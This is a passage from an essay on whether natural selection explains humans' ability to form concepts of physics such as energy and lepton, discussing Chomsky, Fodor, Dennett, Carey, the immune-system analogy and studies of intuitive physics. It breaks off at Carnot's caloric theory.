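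Chomsky called the match partial. If it came about by luck, we might expect people to succeed brilliantly at some subjects and hardly at all at others, and he believes this has happened. But we would see the same pattern if some subjects were harder than others, so it isn't much evidence for luck.

Step 2 is the core of the argument, and two separate reasons support it. First, physics came too late for selection to act on it. Second, even if physics had come much earlier, understanding it would have made no difference to reproduction.

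### The argument from timing

Gene variants spread slowly even when they help. Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone carries one copy of a gene, and that people with a certain variant of it leave 1 per cent more surviving children than people without it. If 1 per cent of people have the variant at the start, the odds of having it are 1 to 99. Each generation multiplies those odds by about 1.01. By the time 99 per cent have it, the odds are 99 to 1, which is 9,801 times as high.

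The number of generations this takes, t, is roughly the change in the natural logarithm of the odds divided by the advantage, s:

t ≈ [ln(99) − ln(1/99)] / s = 9.19 / 0.01 = 919.

At 25 years to a generation, that is about 23,000 years.

Physicists began to use "energy" in its modern sense around 1850, about seven generations ago, and "lepton" in 1948, about three generations ago. In seven generations, a variant with a 1 per cent advantage would go from 1 per cent of the population to 1.07 per cent. To reach 99 per cent in seven generations, its carriers would need to have nearly four times as many surviving children as everyone else. To reach it in three, they would need to have 21 times as many.

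Even these figures overstate how easily selection could have favoured a concept from physics, because few people use such concepts in their work. Suppose one carrier in a thousand becomes a physicist, and physicists have 10 per cent more children as a result. The variant's average advantage is then only 0.01 per cent, and it needs 2.3 million years to spread. A new variant also starts as a single copy rather than in 1 per cent of the population. Population geneticists have known since the 1920s that a single copy with a 1 per cent advantage has only about a 2 per cent chance of surviving random loss in its early generations.

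Selection sometimes works faster than this. The variants that allow adults to digest milk appear to have spread through parts of Europe and Africa in less than 10,000 years, which implies a selective advantage of several per cent. With a 5 per cent advantage, a variant takes about 4,600 years to rise from a frequency of 1 per cent to 99 per cent, which is still far longer than anyone has had a concept of energy.

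The argument from timing is secure, but it will not hold forever. If understanding energy somehow gave people 1 per cent more children from now on, selection could spread an aptitude for it by about the year 25,000.

### The argument from irrelevance

Suppose that a band of people half a million years ago had acquired the concept of a lepton. They had no detectors or accelerators, and nothing they could do with a stone, a fire or an antelope depended on whether electrons and neutrinos belong to the same family of particles. They would have eaten as well as their neighbours and raised as many children, so s in the formula above is zero. As s approaches zero, t grows without limit, and when s is zero the odds change only by chance, even over ten million years.

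Selection could not have shaped the concept of a lepton, because the concept is too recent and had no bearing on reproduction. For the concept of a germ, only the timing rules out selection. Understanding that invisible living things cause many diseases could have saved children's lives in any century, but most doctors accepted the idea only in the late nineteenth century.

Energy is a harder case, because our ancestors had to deal with much that it describes. They judged how tired a chase would make them, how hard a falling rock would hit and how long a fire would keep them warm. But they could make these judgements with separate cues, such as hunger, weight and heat, whereas the physicist's concept covers all of them with one quantity. Warming a litre of water by one degree Celsius takes as much energy as lifting it about 427 metres, and it is hard to see how knowing that would have helped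 a forager. So the argument from irrelevance applies to the general concept of energy, though not to every judgement that physicists now explain with it.

Peirce would have objected to Chomsky's first premise, since he thought that everyday survival gave our ancestors some hint of physics. But like Chomsky, he expected evolution to be a poor guide to atoms, and he inferred that physicists would make little progress on them. Physicists had made a great deal of progress by the time Chomsky wrote, and he concluded that they had been lucky.

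### Problems, mysteries and the science-forming faculty

If nothing fitted the human mind to the truth about nature, there may be truths that humans can't reach. Since the 1970s, Chomsky has distinguished problems, which fall within human cognitive capacities, from mysteries, which do not. He illustrates the distinction with rats in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (Chomsky, 2014), a lecture he gave at the Vatican. He maintains that no amount of training will teach a rat to run a maze that requires a right turn at every prime-numbered junction, because rats lack the concept of a prime number. The claim seems plausible, though he cites no experiment.

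What counts as a mystery depends on the creature. Prime numbers may be a mystery to rats but not to humans, and ants and bees navigate by instinct in ways that no unaided human can. Chomsky argues that humans should be grateful to have limits. The genes that allow an embryo to grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings. Without such limits, it would grow into a shapeless blob that reflected the accidents of its surroundings. He expects that whatever allows the mind to understand some things will likewise keep it from understanding others. He calls this a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology.

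It may be a truism that the mind has limits of some kind, but we can't infer from this where they are. A creature with a fixed brain might be like a pocket calculator, which can do only a few things, or like a laptop, which also has a fixed design but can run any program that fits in its memory.

Chomsky conjectures that humans have an innate "science-forming faculty" that lets them construct theories in some domains and not in others. He returned to the idea in *What Kind of Creatures Are We?* (2016). In his review of the book, the philosopher Pierre Jacob compares the faculty to universal grammar. Universal grammar determines which languages humans can acquire, and the science-forming faculty is supposed to determine which scientific hypotheses they can reach.

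Chomsky cites the history of physics as evidence of limits on human understanding. Galileo and Descartes believed that understanding something in nature meant seeing how a craftsman could build it from parts that push one another. Newton's gravity acts across empty space, with nothing to do the pushing. Newton called this an absurdity and looked for a way around it for the rest of his life. Later physicists stopped worrying about it and used the theory. In the 2014 lecture, Chomsky concludes that scientists had quietly lowered their aim from making the world intelligible to making theories about it intelligible.

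This episode is relevant to concepts such as energy because it shows that people can use a concept correctly even when it conflicts with their common sense. But it is a weak example of a limit on science, because the rat never gets out of the maze. Even if gravity was a mystery, people discovered its law, and Newton's theory predicted the motions of the planets.

Jacob finds a related tension in Chomsky's position. If scientists no longer demand that the world make sense to them, then what is mysterious to common sense should no longer hold them back. Chomsky could reply that the science-forming faculty has its own, separate limits. But the puzzlement of Newton and his contemporaries was a failure of common sense, so it would not be evidence of those limits.

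The philosopher Colin McGinn applied the idea of mysteries to consciousness in "Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?" (1989). He supposed that some natural property of the brain explains why we have experiences, but argued that humans cannot form a concept of it. Introspection reveals only our experiences, and we find none of them when we examine a brain. McGinn thought that the concepts we introduce to explain what we observe in the brain could never explain experience. This last step is doubtful. Physicists have introduced concepts, such as the quantum state, that resemble nothing anyone has seen, so it is hard to predict what people will be unable to conceive.

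### Is there such a faculty?

In "On the Very Idea of a Science Forming Faculty" (2002), John Collins argues that the case for the proposal is weak. He accepts that we can sensibly call particular questions problems or mysteries, but denies that a special faculty best explains why we have not been able to answer some of them. He also doubts that science is the kind of activity that could come from a single mental faculty, as knowledge of grammar might.

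The comparison with grammar looks weak. Children everywhere learn to talk at about the same age and without lessons, but most people never construct a scientific theory, and those who do have usually spent many years at school. Jacob points out that learning a theory depends on explicit teaching, and that scientists work by cooperating and disagreeing in public, whereas the faculty Chomsky proposes is a property of individual minds.

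Chomsky can answer the point about teaching by saying that whoever first thinks of a theory cannot have learned it from a teacher, and that Peirce's puzzle was about these first thinkers. But their teachers had taught them the mathematics and the older theories that suggested the new one, so their education may have shaped their guesses.

Chomsky could also retreat to the weaker claim that "science-forming faculty" is just a label for whatever mental capacities people use to do science. Such capacities surely exist and have limits, but the label would then no longer explain anything. To explain why people found quantum theory but have not explained free choice, he would need to describe which hypotheses the faculty admits. Linguists have tried to do this for grammar, but nobody has produced such a description for the science-forming faculty.

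### Dennett's objections

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, Dennett (1995) accuses Chomsky of refusing to accept evolutionary explanations of the mind. In a section called *Chomsky Contra Darwin*, he recalls suggesting in 1980 that, if language is largely inborn, psychologists will have to leave the question of how humans acquired it to evolutionary biologists. Chomsky did not see the point. Dennett says it took him years to understand that this was because Chomsky believed the capacity for language was inborn but did not believe natural selection had designed it.

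Chomsky offered another explanation in 1988, speculating that a mutation long ago gave humans the capacity for "discrete infinity", the power to combine separate items without end, as people do when they count or lengthen a sentence. He thought that other features of language might result from physical laws that apply to any brain of a certain complexity. Dennett replies that even if there are such laws, they could shape living things only through some process of selection. He also argues that a structure can begin as a side effect of a larger brain and still become an adaptation once selection has improved it. For the detailed case he relies on Pinker and Bloom, who argue that the ability to use grammar evolved in the same way as other complex abilities, such as echolocation in bats.

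Dennett seems to have the stronger argument about language, which is old, useful and common to all human societies. Particle physics is none of these things, so his objection does not refute Chomsky's 1988 argument. Dennett holds that selection gave people brains that generate and test ideas, and that this eventually allowed them to test theories deliberately, but he does not claim that selection favoured the concepts of physics.

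His objection does show that Chomsky's alternative doesn't explain why people think of true theories. Physical laws might explain the structure of a brain, as they explain why snowflakes have six sides. But theories, unlike the shapes of snowflakes, can be true or false. If physical laws alone gave the brain its structure, it would still be a matter of luck that people with such brains think of true theories.

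Dennett also claims that human minds show no signs of "cognitive closure", McGinn's term for being unable to form the concepts that some truth requires, and he credits language for this. He asks whether anyone can give a good reason to think that a literate person could not, even in principle, understand some five-hundred-page book of short, grammatical sentences. Presumably enough such books could set out any theory.

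The obvious reply is that people can parse a sentence without understanding it. Someone who opens a textbook of quantum field theory can often parse every sentence on a page and learn nothing from it. Dennett could say that this person should have started with an easier book, and for quantum field theory he would be right, since thousands of students do learn it in stages. But their success does not show that people could reach every truth this way, which is the question at issue.

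The physicist David Deutsch is even more optimistic than Dennett. He believes that since people learned to look for better explanations and to criticise the ones they have, there has been no limit to what they can understand. Chomsky answers that an infinite set can still have limits. English, for example, contains infinitely many sentences, but none of them is Greek. This shows that humans could go on finding new explanations forever and still miss some, but not that they will.

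It is hard to see how we could identify a mystery, because a question beyond human reach looks the same to us as one that nobody has answered yet. One of Chomsky's own examples is a reason for caution. In 1927 Bertrand Russell observed that scientists could not reduce the laws of chemistry to those of physics. Soon afterwards they unified the two subjects, but only because quantum theory had transformed physics. Someone who called chemical bonding a mystery in 1920 could have cited decades of failure and would still have been wrong. Chomsky, however, has usually claimed only that something might be a mystery. Dennett notes that Chomsky said this about free will in 1975, and that others then exaggerated the suggestion into a scientific proof.

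### What selection could still have favoured

In step 2 of the 1988 argument, Chomsky treats the ability to solve the problems of physics as a separate trait. But people may solve those problems with abilities that have other uses. Nobody's ancestors left more children because they could play the piano, and pianos are only about three centuries old. Both of Chomsky's reasons therefore rule out selection for piano playing, but selection still shaped the fingers that pianists use.

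Neither of his reasons rules out selection for a general ability to reason about hidden causes, which could have helped people track animals. There was also enough time for it to evolve. Peirce thought that humans had been thinking for twenty or thirty thousand years, which is barely long enough for one variant with a 1 per cent advantage to spread. The oldest fossils that many palaeontologists assign to our species are about 300,000 years old, or some 12,000 generations. That is long enough for thirteen such variants to spread one after another, and many more if they spread at the same time.

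Selection for a general ability would explain why people can propose and test hypotheses, but not by itself why their hypotheses about particles turn out so well. Nobody designed leptons to fit human minds, whereas fingers suit pianos because piano makers designed the keys to fit human hands.

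## Where concepts that were never selected for could come from

If selection never favoured the concepts of physics, people must have got them some other way. Concept nativists think the mind contained them all along, even though no ancestor had a use for them. Other theorists think selection favoured more general abilities, such as judging amounts or reading footprints, and that people later used those abilities to build new concepts.

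### Fodor's argument that nobody learns a new concept

Fodor argued for concept nativism from how people learn words. In one of his examples, retold in Faculty of Language's *Fodor on concepts* (2013), an experimenter shows a learner a series of cards and asks her which are "miv". She is rewarded for right answers and punished for wrong ones. Suppose the miv cards are the red squares. She might first guess that "miv" means red, then see a red circle that isn't miv and guess again. Once she guesses "red and square", all her answers are right. She has learned what the word means, but she could not have made that guess without already having the concepts of red and square.

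Fodor's argument concerns concepts that a learner cannot put together in this way. It runs roughly as follows:

1. To learn a concept is to form a hypothesis about which things fall under it, and to test that hypothesis.
2. A learner can test only hypotheses that she is able to think.
3. A primitive concept is one that she cannot build from her other concepts, so the right hypothesis about it has to contain the concept itself.
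4. So a learner who can test the right hypothesis already has the concept.
5. So nobody learns a primitive concept.

How much this proves depends on how many concepts are primitive, and Fodor changed his mind about that. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) describes three versions of his view. In 1975 he argued mainly that learning cannot increase what a mind can express. In 1981 he added that nearly every concept expressed by a single word is primitive, because attempts to define such words keep failing. Cain explains in *50,000 Innate Concepts* that few English words can be defined as neatly as "bachelor", which means an unmarried man. Fodor concluded that nearly all the rest express innate concepts, including "carburettor", though he admitted that he was not convinced himself. By 2008 he held that people cannot learn even combined concepts, because anyone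 who can wonder whether something is green or triangular already has the concept "green or triangular".

The 1981 version of Fodor's argument works less well for leptons than for doorknobs. Rule and Piantadosi note that the exceptions Fodor allowed were mostly technical concepts designed to be definable, such as prime number. Lepton looks like one of these. A student who already has the concepts of a particle and of the strong force can combine them into "a particle with no known parts that the strong force does not affect". But she first needs the concept of a force. Physicists explain force and mass in terms of each other, so she can't get either concept from definitions alone. Fodor's argument still applies to whichever concept she needs first.

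### Putnam's carburettors and Chomsky's antibodies

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that evolution could not have given the mind such concepts, because it would have had to "anticipate all the contingencies of future physical and cultural environments". He later gave "quantum potential" and "macroeconomic" as examples. Science and Revolution's *Chomsky says that concepts such as book and carburetor are innate* (2018) repeats Dennett's joke asking whether Aristotle, if he had an innate concept of an aeroplane, also had one of a discount return fare between Boston and London.

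In *New Horizons in the Study of Language and Mind* (2000), Chomsky defended the idea that the concept of a carburettor is innate. He pointed out that evolution could have given people a concept that later proved useful without foreseeing its use. He also thought that immunologists had once made the same mistake as Putnam. An antibody is a protein that sticks to a particular foreign molecule, called its antigen. There are so many possible antigens, including molecules chemists have only just invented, that it seemed absurd for the body to have an antibody ready for each.

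Immunologists used to think that an antigen determines the structure of the antibody made against it. According to Living Control Systems' *Without Miracles*, Breinl and Haurowitz proposed in 1930 that the antigen serves as a mould for the antibody, and the chemist Linus Pauling developed the idea. In 1955 the immunologist Niels Jerne proposed instead that the body makes a great variety of antibodies in advance, and that the antigen selects those that fit, which the body then copies. His view largely prevailed. In his Nobel lecture, *The Generative Grammar of the Immune System* (1984), Jerne put the number of different antibodies in one animal at more than ten million and compared this variety to the endless number of sentences that a grammar allows.

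Chomsky's reply defeats Putnam's objection as Putnam stated it, because the immune system shows that a body can be ready for something no ancestor met, without any foresight. Faculty of Language's *Two shortish perusables* (2015) calls Putnam's case an argument from incredulity, which seems fair. But the immune system's readiness comes from how the body makes antibodies, and we need to ask whether concepts form in a similar way.

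### What the immune system inherits

The body does not inherit a gene for each antibody. It makes them in B cells, a kind of white blood cell, roughly as follows:

1. As a B cell develops, it cuts up part of its own DNA and joins a few segments together, choosing more or less at random. In humans, one of the two kinds of protein chain in an antibody uses a segment from each of three sets, with about 40, 23 and 6 members. That allows 40 × 23 × 6 = 5,520 combinations. The other kind of chain comes in about 320 combinations.
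2. The two chains together allow 5,520 × 320, or nearly 1.8 million, antibodies from about 150 segments. The cell also adds and removes DNA letters at the joins, which raises the number of possibilities enormously.
3. The body eliminates or silences many of the cells whose antibodies would attack its own tissues.
4. When an antigen arrives, it sticks to the few B cells that happen to fit it. Those cells multiply, and each descendant can release about 2,000 antibodies a second.
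5. The antibody genes mutate as the cells multiply, and the cells that bind the antigen best come to dominate.

People therefore inherit the gene segments and the machinery that shuffles them, not an antibody to a newly invented chemical. Even identical twins end up with largely different antibodies. The body makes new B cells throughout life, although Jerne first supposed, according to the American Association of Immunologists, that all antibodies form before birth. That would have been much closer to Chomsky's "innate stock of concepts".

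The immune analogy is hard to combine with Fodor's argument. A few genes can provide for millions of antibodies only because antibodies have parts, but Fodor's concepts are primitive, so they aren't made of smaller concepts. Rule and Piantadosi mention that the English Wiktionary has more than 1.4 million entries, while humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes. Genes work in combination, so these numbers don't rule out innate concepts. But if the concepts come from combinations, they probably have parts of some kind, and each person may have to assemble the concepts from those parts.

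It is also hard to identify what would select among concepts as an antigen selects among B cells. A mouse has about 100 million B cells, which can all encounter an antigen within days, whereas a physicist can think about only a few hypotheses at once. An antibody also touches its antigen, and the chemistry of the two surfaces determines whether they stick. Physicists have to test the concept of a lepton indirectly, by deriving a prediction from a theory that uses it and comparing that prediction with a measurement, which may take years.

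The third step has an even less promising counterpart. People reject ideas that conflict with what they already believe, which saves them from considering much nonsense, but a physicist who always did this would have rejected quantum theory.

Jerne explains that antibodies need not fit perfectly, so one antibody can recognise several similar molecules. That is partly why ten million of them are enough. An innate concept might likewise fit energy roughly, but a rough fit would not explain the precision of modern physics. In the immune system, a close fit comes from step 5, after the antigen has arrived. If concepts work the same way, inheritance explains why people have candidate concepts, and the ones that survive fit because people test them during their lifetimes.

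### Inborn without being an adaptation

In *Spencerism and the Causal Theory of Reference*, Hinzen also uses Jerne's work to support a more general claim, that the world cannot put a concept into anyone's head and can only provide a use for one that is already there. Herbert Spencer thought that ideas become connected in the mind because the things they stand for go together in experience. Hinzen compares this with the old story that giraffes grew long necks because they needed to reach high leaves. His own view resembles Darwin's explanation, in which tall trees do not lengthen necks but give an advantage to animals whose necks are already longer for some other reason.

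On this view, a concept can be inborn without being an adaptation to the thing it stands for. Suppose a chance change in how brains grow gave people a new mental structure. It might have spread because it helped with something else, or because it did no harm. Thousands of generations later, someone could find that it applies to particles. The concept would be a by-product that turned out to be useful, as the redness of an antelope's blood would be if it one day helped a vet find a wound.

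Hinzen illustrates his view with a vending machine that recognises euro coins. If its owner moves it from Germany to Italy, it will accept coins it has never handled, and it will also accept well-made toy money. He argues that we should explain what the machine accepts by its inner workings, not the other way round. The example does not quite suit his purpose, because engineers designed those workings to recognise euros, and without engineers it would be astonishing to find a machine that accepted them.

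Fodor noticed a difficulty for this kind of view. If experience merely triggers concepts that people already have, it is unclear why they get the concept of a doorknob from doorknobs and not from giraffes. Hinzen answers that doorknobs select the concept from the available variants, as tall trees select long necks. But trees select long necks because giraffes with shorter ones go hungry. For doorknobs to select a concept in the same way, having the wrong one must also cause a person trouble, perhaps by leading to false expectations about doorknobs. Correcting that mistake looks a lot like testing a hypothesis.

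Hinzen concedes in a footnote that if concepts are primitive, it is unclear how they could have arisen gradually. Natural selection can build an eye because slightly better eyes are useful along the way, but a primitive concept has no halfway stage, so each would have had to appear complete, by luck. Hinzen accepts that our concepts may not track the world at all. He observes that people still think in terms of fire, earth, air and water, although only water turned out to be a natural kind. So he can explain how people might have a concept that none of their ancestors needed, but it remains a coincidence if anything in the world corresponds to it.

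### Ways to make a new concept

Laurence and Margolis write in *Radical Concept Nativism* that few people accept Fodor's conclusion, but that it has been hard to say what is wrong with his argument. Two replies to it are especially relevant to physics.

Daniel Weiskopf proposes that people can coin a mental symbol for something they know only by description. In *The origins of concepts* (2020), he argues that several such mechanisms produce new primitive concepts and should count as learning. Rule and Piantadosi retell his example of a person who first thinks of a sandwich as "the thing I had for lunch". Once she has a separate symbol for it, she can think about sandwiches that nobody had for lunch. A physicist could similarly start with "whatever leaves these tracks", name it, and then find out what else it does. She would need only the concepts in the description and a guess that the tracks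 have a single kind of cause, without already knowing what an electron is.

Rule and Piantadosi dispute the assumption that a concept without other concepts inside it must have no parts. A computer file, for example, usually contains no smaller files, but it consists of bits. They think concepts are computations built from simpler computations, which need not themselves be concepts. They also argue that the human mind is a universal computer, meaning that with enough time and memory it could carry out any computation. If so, learning could not add to what a mind can express in principle, because the mind could already express every computation.

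Real minds have limited time and memory, however, so learning can change which thoughts they are able to think. Rule and Piantadosi imagine a mind that can hold only five symbols at once, so it cannot think a thought that needs six. If it groups the six into two sets of three and names each set, it can think the same thought with two symbols. Physics students do something similar when they learn to treat mass times velocity as a single quantity, momentum.

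If Rule and Piantadosi are right, the mind's basic design does not make any concept impossible for humans to form, which would weaken Chomsky's comparison between humans and rats in a maze. He could reply that people are disposed never to consider some of the concepts they could form. The claim that the mind is a universal computer is also disputable. Its supporters point out that people can learn programming languages and work out what programs will do, but people usually need paper to work through a long program.

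None of this explains why physicists form the right concepts. Rule and Piantadosi describe learning as choosing among all the computations a mind could express, and they stress that the choice takes information. Peirce's problem therefore remains, because someone who can express all trillion hypotheses still needs about 40 bits of information to choose the true one.

### Wallace's puzzle

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, came to believe that it could not explain the human intellect. He had spent about twelve years in the Amazon and the Malay Archipelago. He thought the people he met there had brains almost as good as those of European philosophers, but that their way of life required little of that ability. In an 1870 essay he wrote that natural selection should have given them only "a brain a little superior to that of an ape". Darwin, who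 had anticipated an earlier version of this argument, wrote to him that he hoped Wallace had not murdered "your own and my child", meaning their theory.

In *Darwinism* (1889), Wallace also argued that natural selection had not produced mathematical talent. Abilities an animal needs to survive, such as running speed, do not vary enormously among healthy members of a species. But he estimated that only about one person in a hundred had real mathematical talent, and that the talent of the best was incomparably greater than everyone else's. He concluded that this talent must have a spiritual source.

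Wallace may well have been right that mathematical talent was never selected for. If it is a by-product, we should expect it to vary as much as talent at the piano does, since selection never weeded out people who lacked it. But it does not follow that the talent has a spiritual source. Wallace also underestimated how much thinking it takes to live by hunting and gathering.

In "The Cognitive Niche" (2010), Steven Pinker argues that selection favoured intuitive ideas about objects, forces, places, substances and other people's intentions because they helped humans overcome the evolved defences of plants and animals, such as poison, speed and thick hides. Other species overcome these defences slowly, by evolving defences and weapons of their own. Humans can do it within a lifetime, by working out how to set a trap, drive a herd towards a cliff or cook the poison out of a root. Language made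 these ideas more valuable, because people could trade what they knew.

Pinker uses metaphor to explain how people got from traps to mathematics. English speakers say that a messenger went from Paris to Istanbul, and also that an inheritance went to a nephew or a light went from green to red. He thinks these expressions show how people apply a way of thinking about movement to ownership or change, where nothing moves. By combining such metaphors, people can think about subjects their ancestors never encountered.

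A speaker can use a dead metaphor without noticing it, so these expressions alone do not show that people think metaphorically. An experiment by Dedre Gentner and Donald Gentner (1983) gives better evidence. They asked students who knew little physics how adding batteries or resistors would affect an electric current. Students who thought of electricity as flowing water did better on the battery questions, and those who thought of it as a moving crowd did better on the resistor questions. When the Gentners taught the analogies to other students, the results were weaker, partly because many students did not understand how water behaves either.

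A metaphor therefore affects which answers someone reaches, but it can lead to a wrong answer as easily as a right one. Pinker's account explains where physicists might get candidate ideas, but not how they could tell in advance that water is a good model for batteries and a worse one for resistors.

### Hunters who test hypotheses

Louis Liebenberg, a South African expert on tracking, argues in *The Art of Tracking* (1990) that science began with hunters. Following clear prints in soft sand requires little reasoning. But on hard ground the trail breaks up, and Kalahari hunters then practise what he calls speculative tracking. They form a hypothesis about what the animal was doing and where it was heading, for example that a wounded antelope would make for the shade beyond a ridge. They go straight there and look for fresh prints, and if they find none, they form another hypothesis. Liebenberg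 reports that they argue freely about the signs and young hunters may contradict their elders.

The anthropologists Nicholas Blurton Jones and Melvin Konner found similar habits among !Kung hunters when they discussed animal behaviour with them in the 1970s. The hunters distinguished carefully between what they had seen, what they had inferred and what somebody had told them. Stander and colleagues (1997) tested Ju/'hoan trackers in Namibia on the prints of animals whose movements the researchers already knew. The trackers were right in about 98 per cent of 569 cases. This shows great skill, but not how much of it comes from explicit hypotheses and how much from long practice at recognising prints.

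In "The Roots of Scientific Reasoning" (2002), the philosopher Peter Carruthers uses Liebenberg's work to argue that hunters and scientists reason in basically the same way. Both infer hidden causes from visible signs and prefer the hypothesis that explains most. On his view, modern scientists differ mainly in having instruments, mathematics, written records and institutions. This would explain why science appeared suddenly even though human brains had hardly changed.

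Present-day hunters are not our ancestors, so their skills are only indirect evidence about what selection favoured. The reasoning they use might also have evolved for other purposes, such as working out who had lied or stolen. The original purpose matters little for physics, since either would have given people an ability to reason about causes they cannot see.

The more serious difference is that the hunter already knows what kind of thing he is looking for. He has seen thousands of antelope, and his hypothesis is about where one of them went. The first physicist to think about electrons had to propose a kind of thing nobody had seen. Hunters also learn within hours whether they were right, and they go hungry if they are wrong too often. Tracking is therefore a much better explanation of why people can test hypotheses than of how they come up with new kinds of thing.

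### How a child might construct the number seven

The psychologist Susan Carey has tried to explain how people create new concepts, with number as her main example. In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) she argues that infants have "core knowledge", a few inborn systems for representing objects, amounts and agents. Two of these systems deal with amounts, but neither can represent exactly seven.

One system keeps track of individual objects, but only up to about three. In an experiment by Lisa Feigenson, Carey and Marc Hauser (2002), infants of ten to twelve months watched someone put crackers into two containers, then crawled to one. They usually chose two crackers over one and three over two, but chose at random between two and four. The other system roughly represents larger amounts. Fei Xu and Elizabeth Spelke (2000) found that six-month-olds could tell 8 dots from 16 but not from 12.

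Carey calls the process that leads from these systems to exact numbers "bootstrapping". It works like this:

1. At about two, a child learns to recite "one, two, three, four, five, six, seven" as if it were a nursery rhyme. The words have an order but no meanings yet.
2. She learns what "one" means. If someone asks her for two toy fish, she grabs a handful.
3. Some months later she learns "two", and later still "three". She connects each word with a memory of a small set of objects, which her core system can represent.
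4. She notices that the words and the sets match. Moving one word along the list goes with adding one object to the set.
5. She concludes that this holds for the whole list. "Seven" therefore means one more than "six", even though she cannot tell seven objects from eight at a glance.

Karen Wynn's studies in the early 1990s support steps 2 and 3, and many researchers have since observed the same slow sequence. Evidence from adults suggests that the list of number words matters too. Pierre Pica and colleagues (2004) tested speakers of Mundurukú, an Amazonian language with no words for exact numbers above about five. The speakers compared large groups of dots about as well as French adults, but had trouble with exact subtraction when the numbers were larger than four or five.

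Step 5 is much less secure. Kathryn Davidson, Kortney Eng and David Barner (2012) tested children who could already count out the right number of objects. Many did not know that adding one object to a set takes you to the next number word, even for numbers they could count to easily. So children seem to learn counting as a procedure first and may draw the general conclusion only years later.

It is also unclear why the child draws that conclusion and not another. Lance Rips and colleagues (2006) pointed out that her evidence also fits a list that eventually starts again, as the days of the week do. As Rule and Piantadosi report, Jacob Beck complains that Carey does not specify which analogies the child could have drawn. Georges Rey objects that a child who can draw the right one must already have been able to express the concept of a natural number, and Hinzen makes a similar complaint about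 Carey's earlier work. This is Fodor's argument again, and the reply about limited memory applies too. A child may be able to express a number in principle but be unable to use it until she has a word for it.

Carey thinks that scientists such as Kepler and Maxwell bootstrap as well. She argues that they too used symbols they only partly understood and gave them more meaning through analogies. But adults give the child a list that already works, and they correct her if she draws the wrong analogy. Nobody could do this for Maxwell, so his analogies had to be tested in another way.

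### What people believe about moving things

If scientists reuse older ideas, those ideas should show up in how people think about physics, including in their mistakes. In 1980 Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green showed about fifty American undergraduates drawings of curved tubes lying flat, seen from above, and asked them to draw the path of a ball after it shot out of each tube. The correct answer is a straight line, because nothing pushes the ball sideways after it leaves the tube. About a third of the students drew a curved path for a C-shaped tube, and about half did so for a spiral. Many of the students had studied physics at school or university.

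In another of McCloskey's studies, students walked across a room and tried to drop a golf ball onto a target on the floor. The ball keeps moving forward as it falls, so they needed to let go before they reached the target. About half let go directly above it. McCloskey also interviewed thirteen students, and eleven explained motion by something like impetus. They thought that a push gives an object a force that keeps it moving until the force runs out. Some medieval philosophers held similar theories.

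These results count against Peirce's claim that a straight line is the natural guess for the path of an undisturbed body. A great many people don't guess a straight line, even after lessons in Newton's laws, though many do.

Later experiments suggest that people do not apply a single theory of impetus everywhere. Mary Kaiser, John Jonides and Joanne Alexander (1986) found that students did better when asked about water coming out of a curled hose, which most of them had seen. A year earlier, Kaiser and other colleagues had reported that students who watched animations of the ball usually recognised the straight path as the natural one. So people may perceive motion more accurately than they reason about it, and some of their mistakes may come from ideas they make up to answer an unfamiliar problem.

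Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel (2012) asked what happens to intuitive ideas when people learn the science. They gave 150 undergraduates 200 statements from ten subjects, including mechanics, heat and genetics, and asked them to judge each as true or false as quickly as possible. Science and intuition agree on half of the statements, such as "The Moon revolves around the Earth", and conflict on the other half, such as "The Earth revolves around the Sun". In all ten subjects, the students were slower and less accurate on the statements where science and intuition conflict.

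This conflict seems to persist in older adults. Shtulman and Kelsey Harrington (2016) found it both in a group of 104 young adults and in a group of 48 older ones, whose average age was 65. It also seems to persist in experts, at least in biology. Robert Goldberg and Sharon Thompson-Schill (2009) found that biology professors were slower to classify plants as living things than to classify animals, although the difference was smaller than it was for students.

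The delay suggests that scientific concepts compete with intuitive ones rather than replace them. It does not show that the intuitive ones are inborn. People grow up watching the Sun cross the sky and hearing adults talk about sunrise, so they could easily have learned the idea that slows them down.

A theory of reused abilities can explain why physics fits the world where a new subject resembles an old one. Counting works for electrons as well as for crackers because both come in whole numbers. But people cannot tell from the ability itself how far the resemblance goes. Treating motion as something a push puts into an object works well enough for boxes but fails for planets, and physicists could find that out only by comparing the idea's predictions with how planets move.

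## How energy and lepton entered physics

Physicists recorded how they arrived at the concepts of energy and lepton, so we can check what shaped those concepts. In both cases, they started with an idea that fit what they already knew and changed it when it didn't match new measurements.

### Two measures of motion

A heavy cart is harder to stop than a light one, and a fast cart is harder to stop than a slow one. Seventeenth-century philosophers wanted a single number for the "force" of a moving body. Descartes multiplied a body's size by its speed, which later writers turned into mass times velocity, or mv, and he believed that the world's total never changes. In 1686 Leibniz argued for mv², which he came to call living force. His argument runs roughly as follows:

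1. Lifting 4 pounds by 1 foot takes as much effort as lifting 1 pound by 4 feet, since either job amounts to lifting a pound by a foot four times.
2. So the two weights should have equal force when they have fallen back down.
3. Galileo had found that a body must fall four times as far to reach twice the speed. If the heavy weight lands with a speed of 1, the light one lands with a speed of 2.
4. At landing, mv is 4 for the heavy weight and 2 for the light one, but mv² is 4 for both.

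Each side was right about something. Suppose that a 1-kilogram ball moving at 3 metres per second hits a 2-kilogram ball at rest, and no motion is lost to heat or sound. The light ball bounces back at 1 metre per second and the heavy one moves off at 2. Descartes multiplied mass by speed and ignored direction, so his total rises from 3 to 5, which refutes his claim that it stays constant. But if we count backward motion as negative, the total of mv stays at 3, and the total of mv² stays at 9.

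If the balls are soft clay and stick together, they move on at 1 metre per second. Total mv is still 3, but mv² drops from 9 to 3. Leibniz supposed that the missing living force had passed into the small parts of the bodies, where nobody could measure it.

In 1788 Lagrange derived the conservation of living force as a theorem of mechanics, but it held only for certain kinds of force and left out friction. *Employment Before Formulation* (Katzir, 2019) shows that from the late 1810s, before there was a general law, Fresnel, Ampère, Faraday and others used similar arguments to get new results about light, electric currents and batteries. They called the conserved quantity by different names and often defined it only vaguely. The children Carey describes similarly recite number words before they know what the words mean.

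### Joule's paddle wheel

In 1824, most scientists thought that heat was a fluid, caloric, which flows from hot bodies to cold ones without loss. The French engineer Sadi Carnot used this idea that year to explain steam engines (Bowler and Morus, 2020, *The Conservation of Energy*). He compared caloric to the water in a mill, which does work by falling to a lower level and is not used up.

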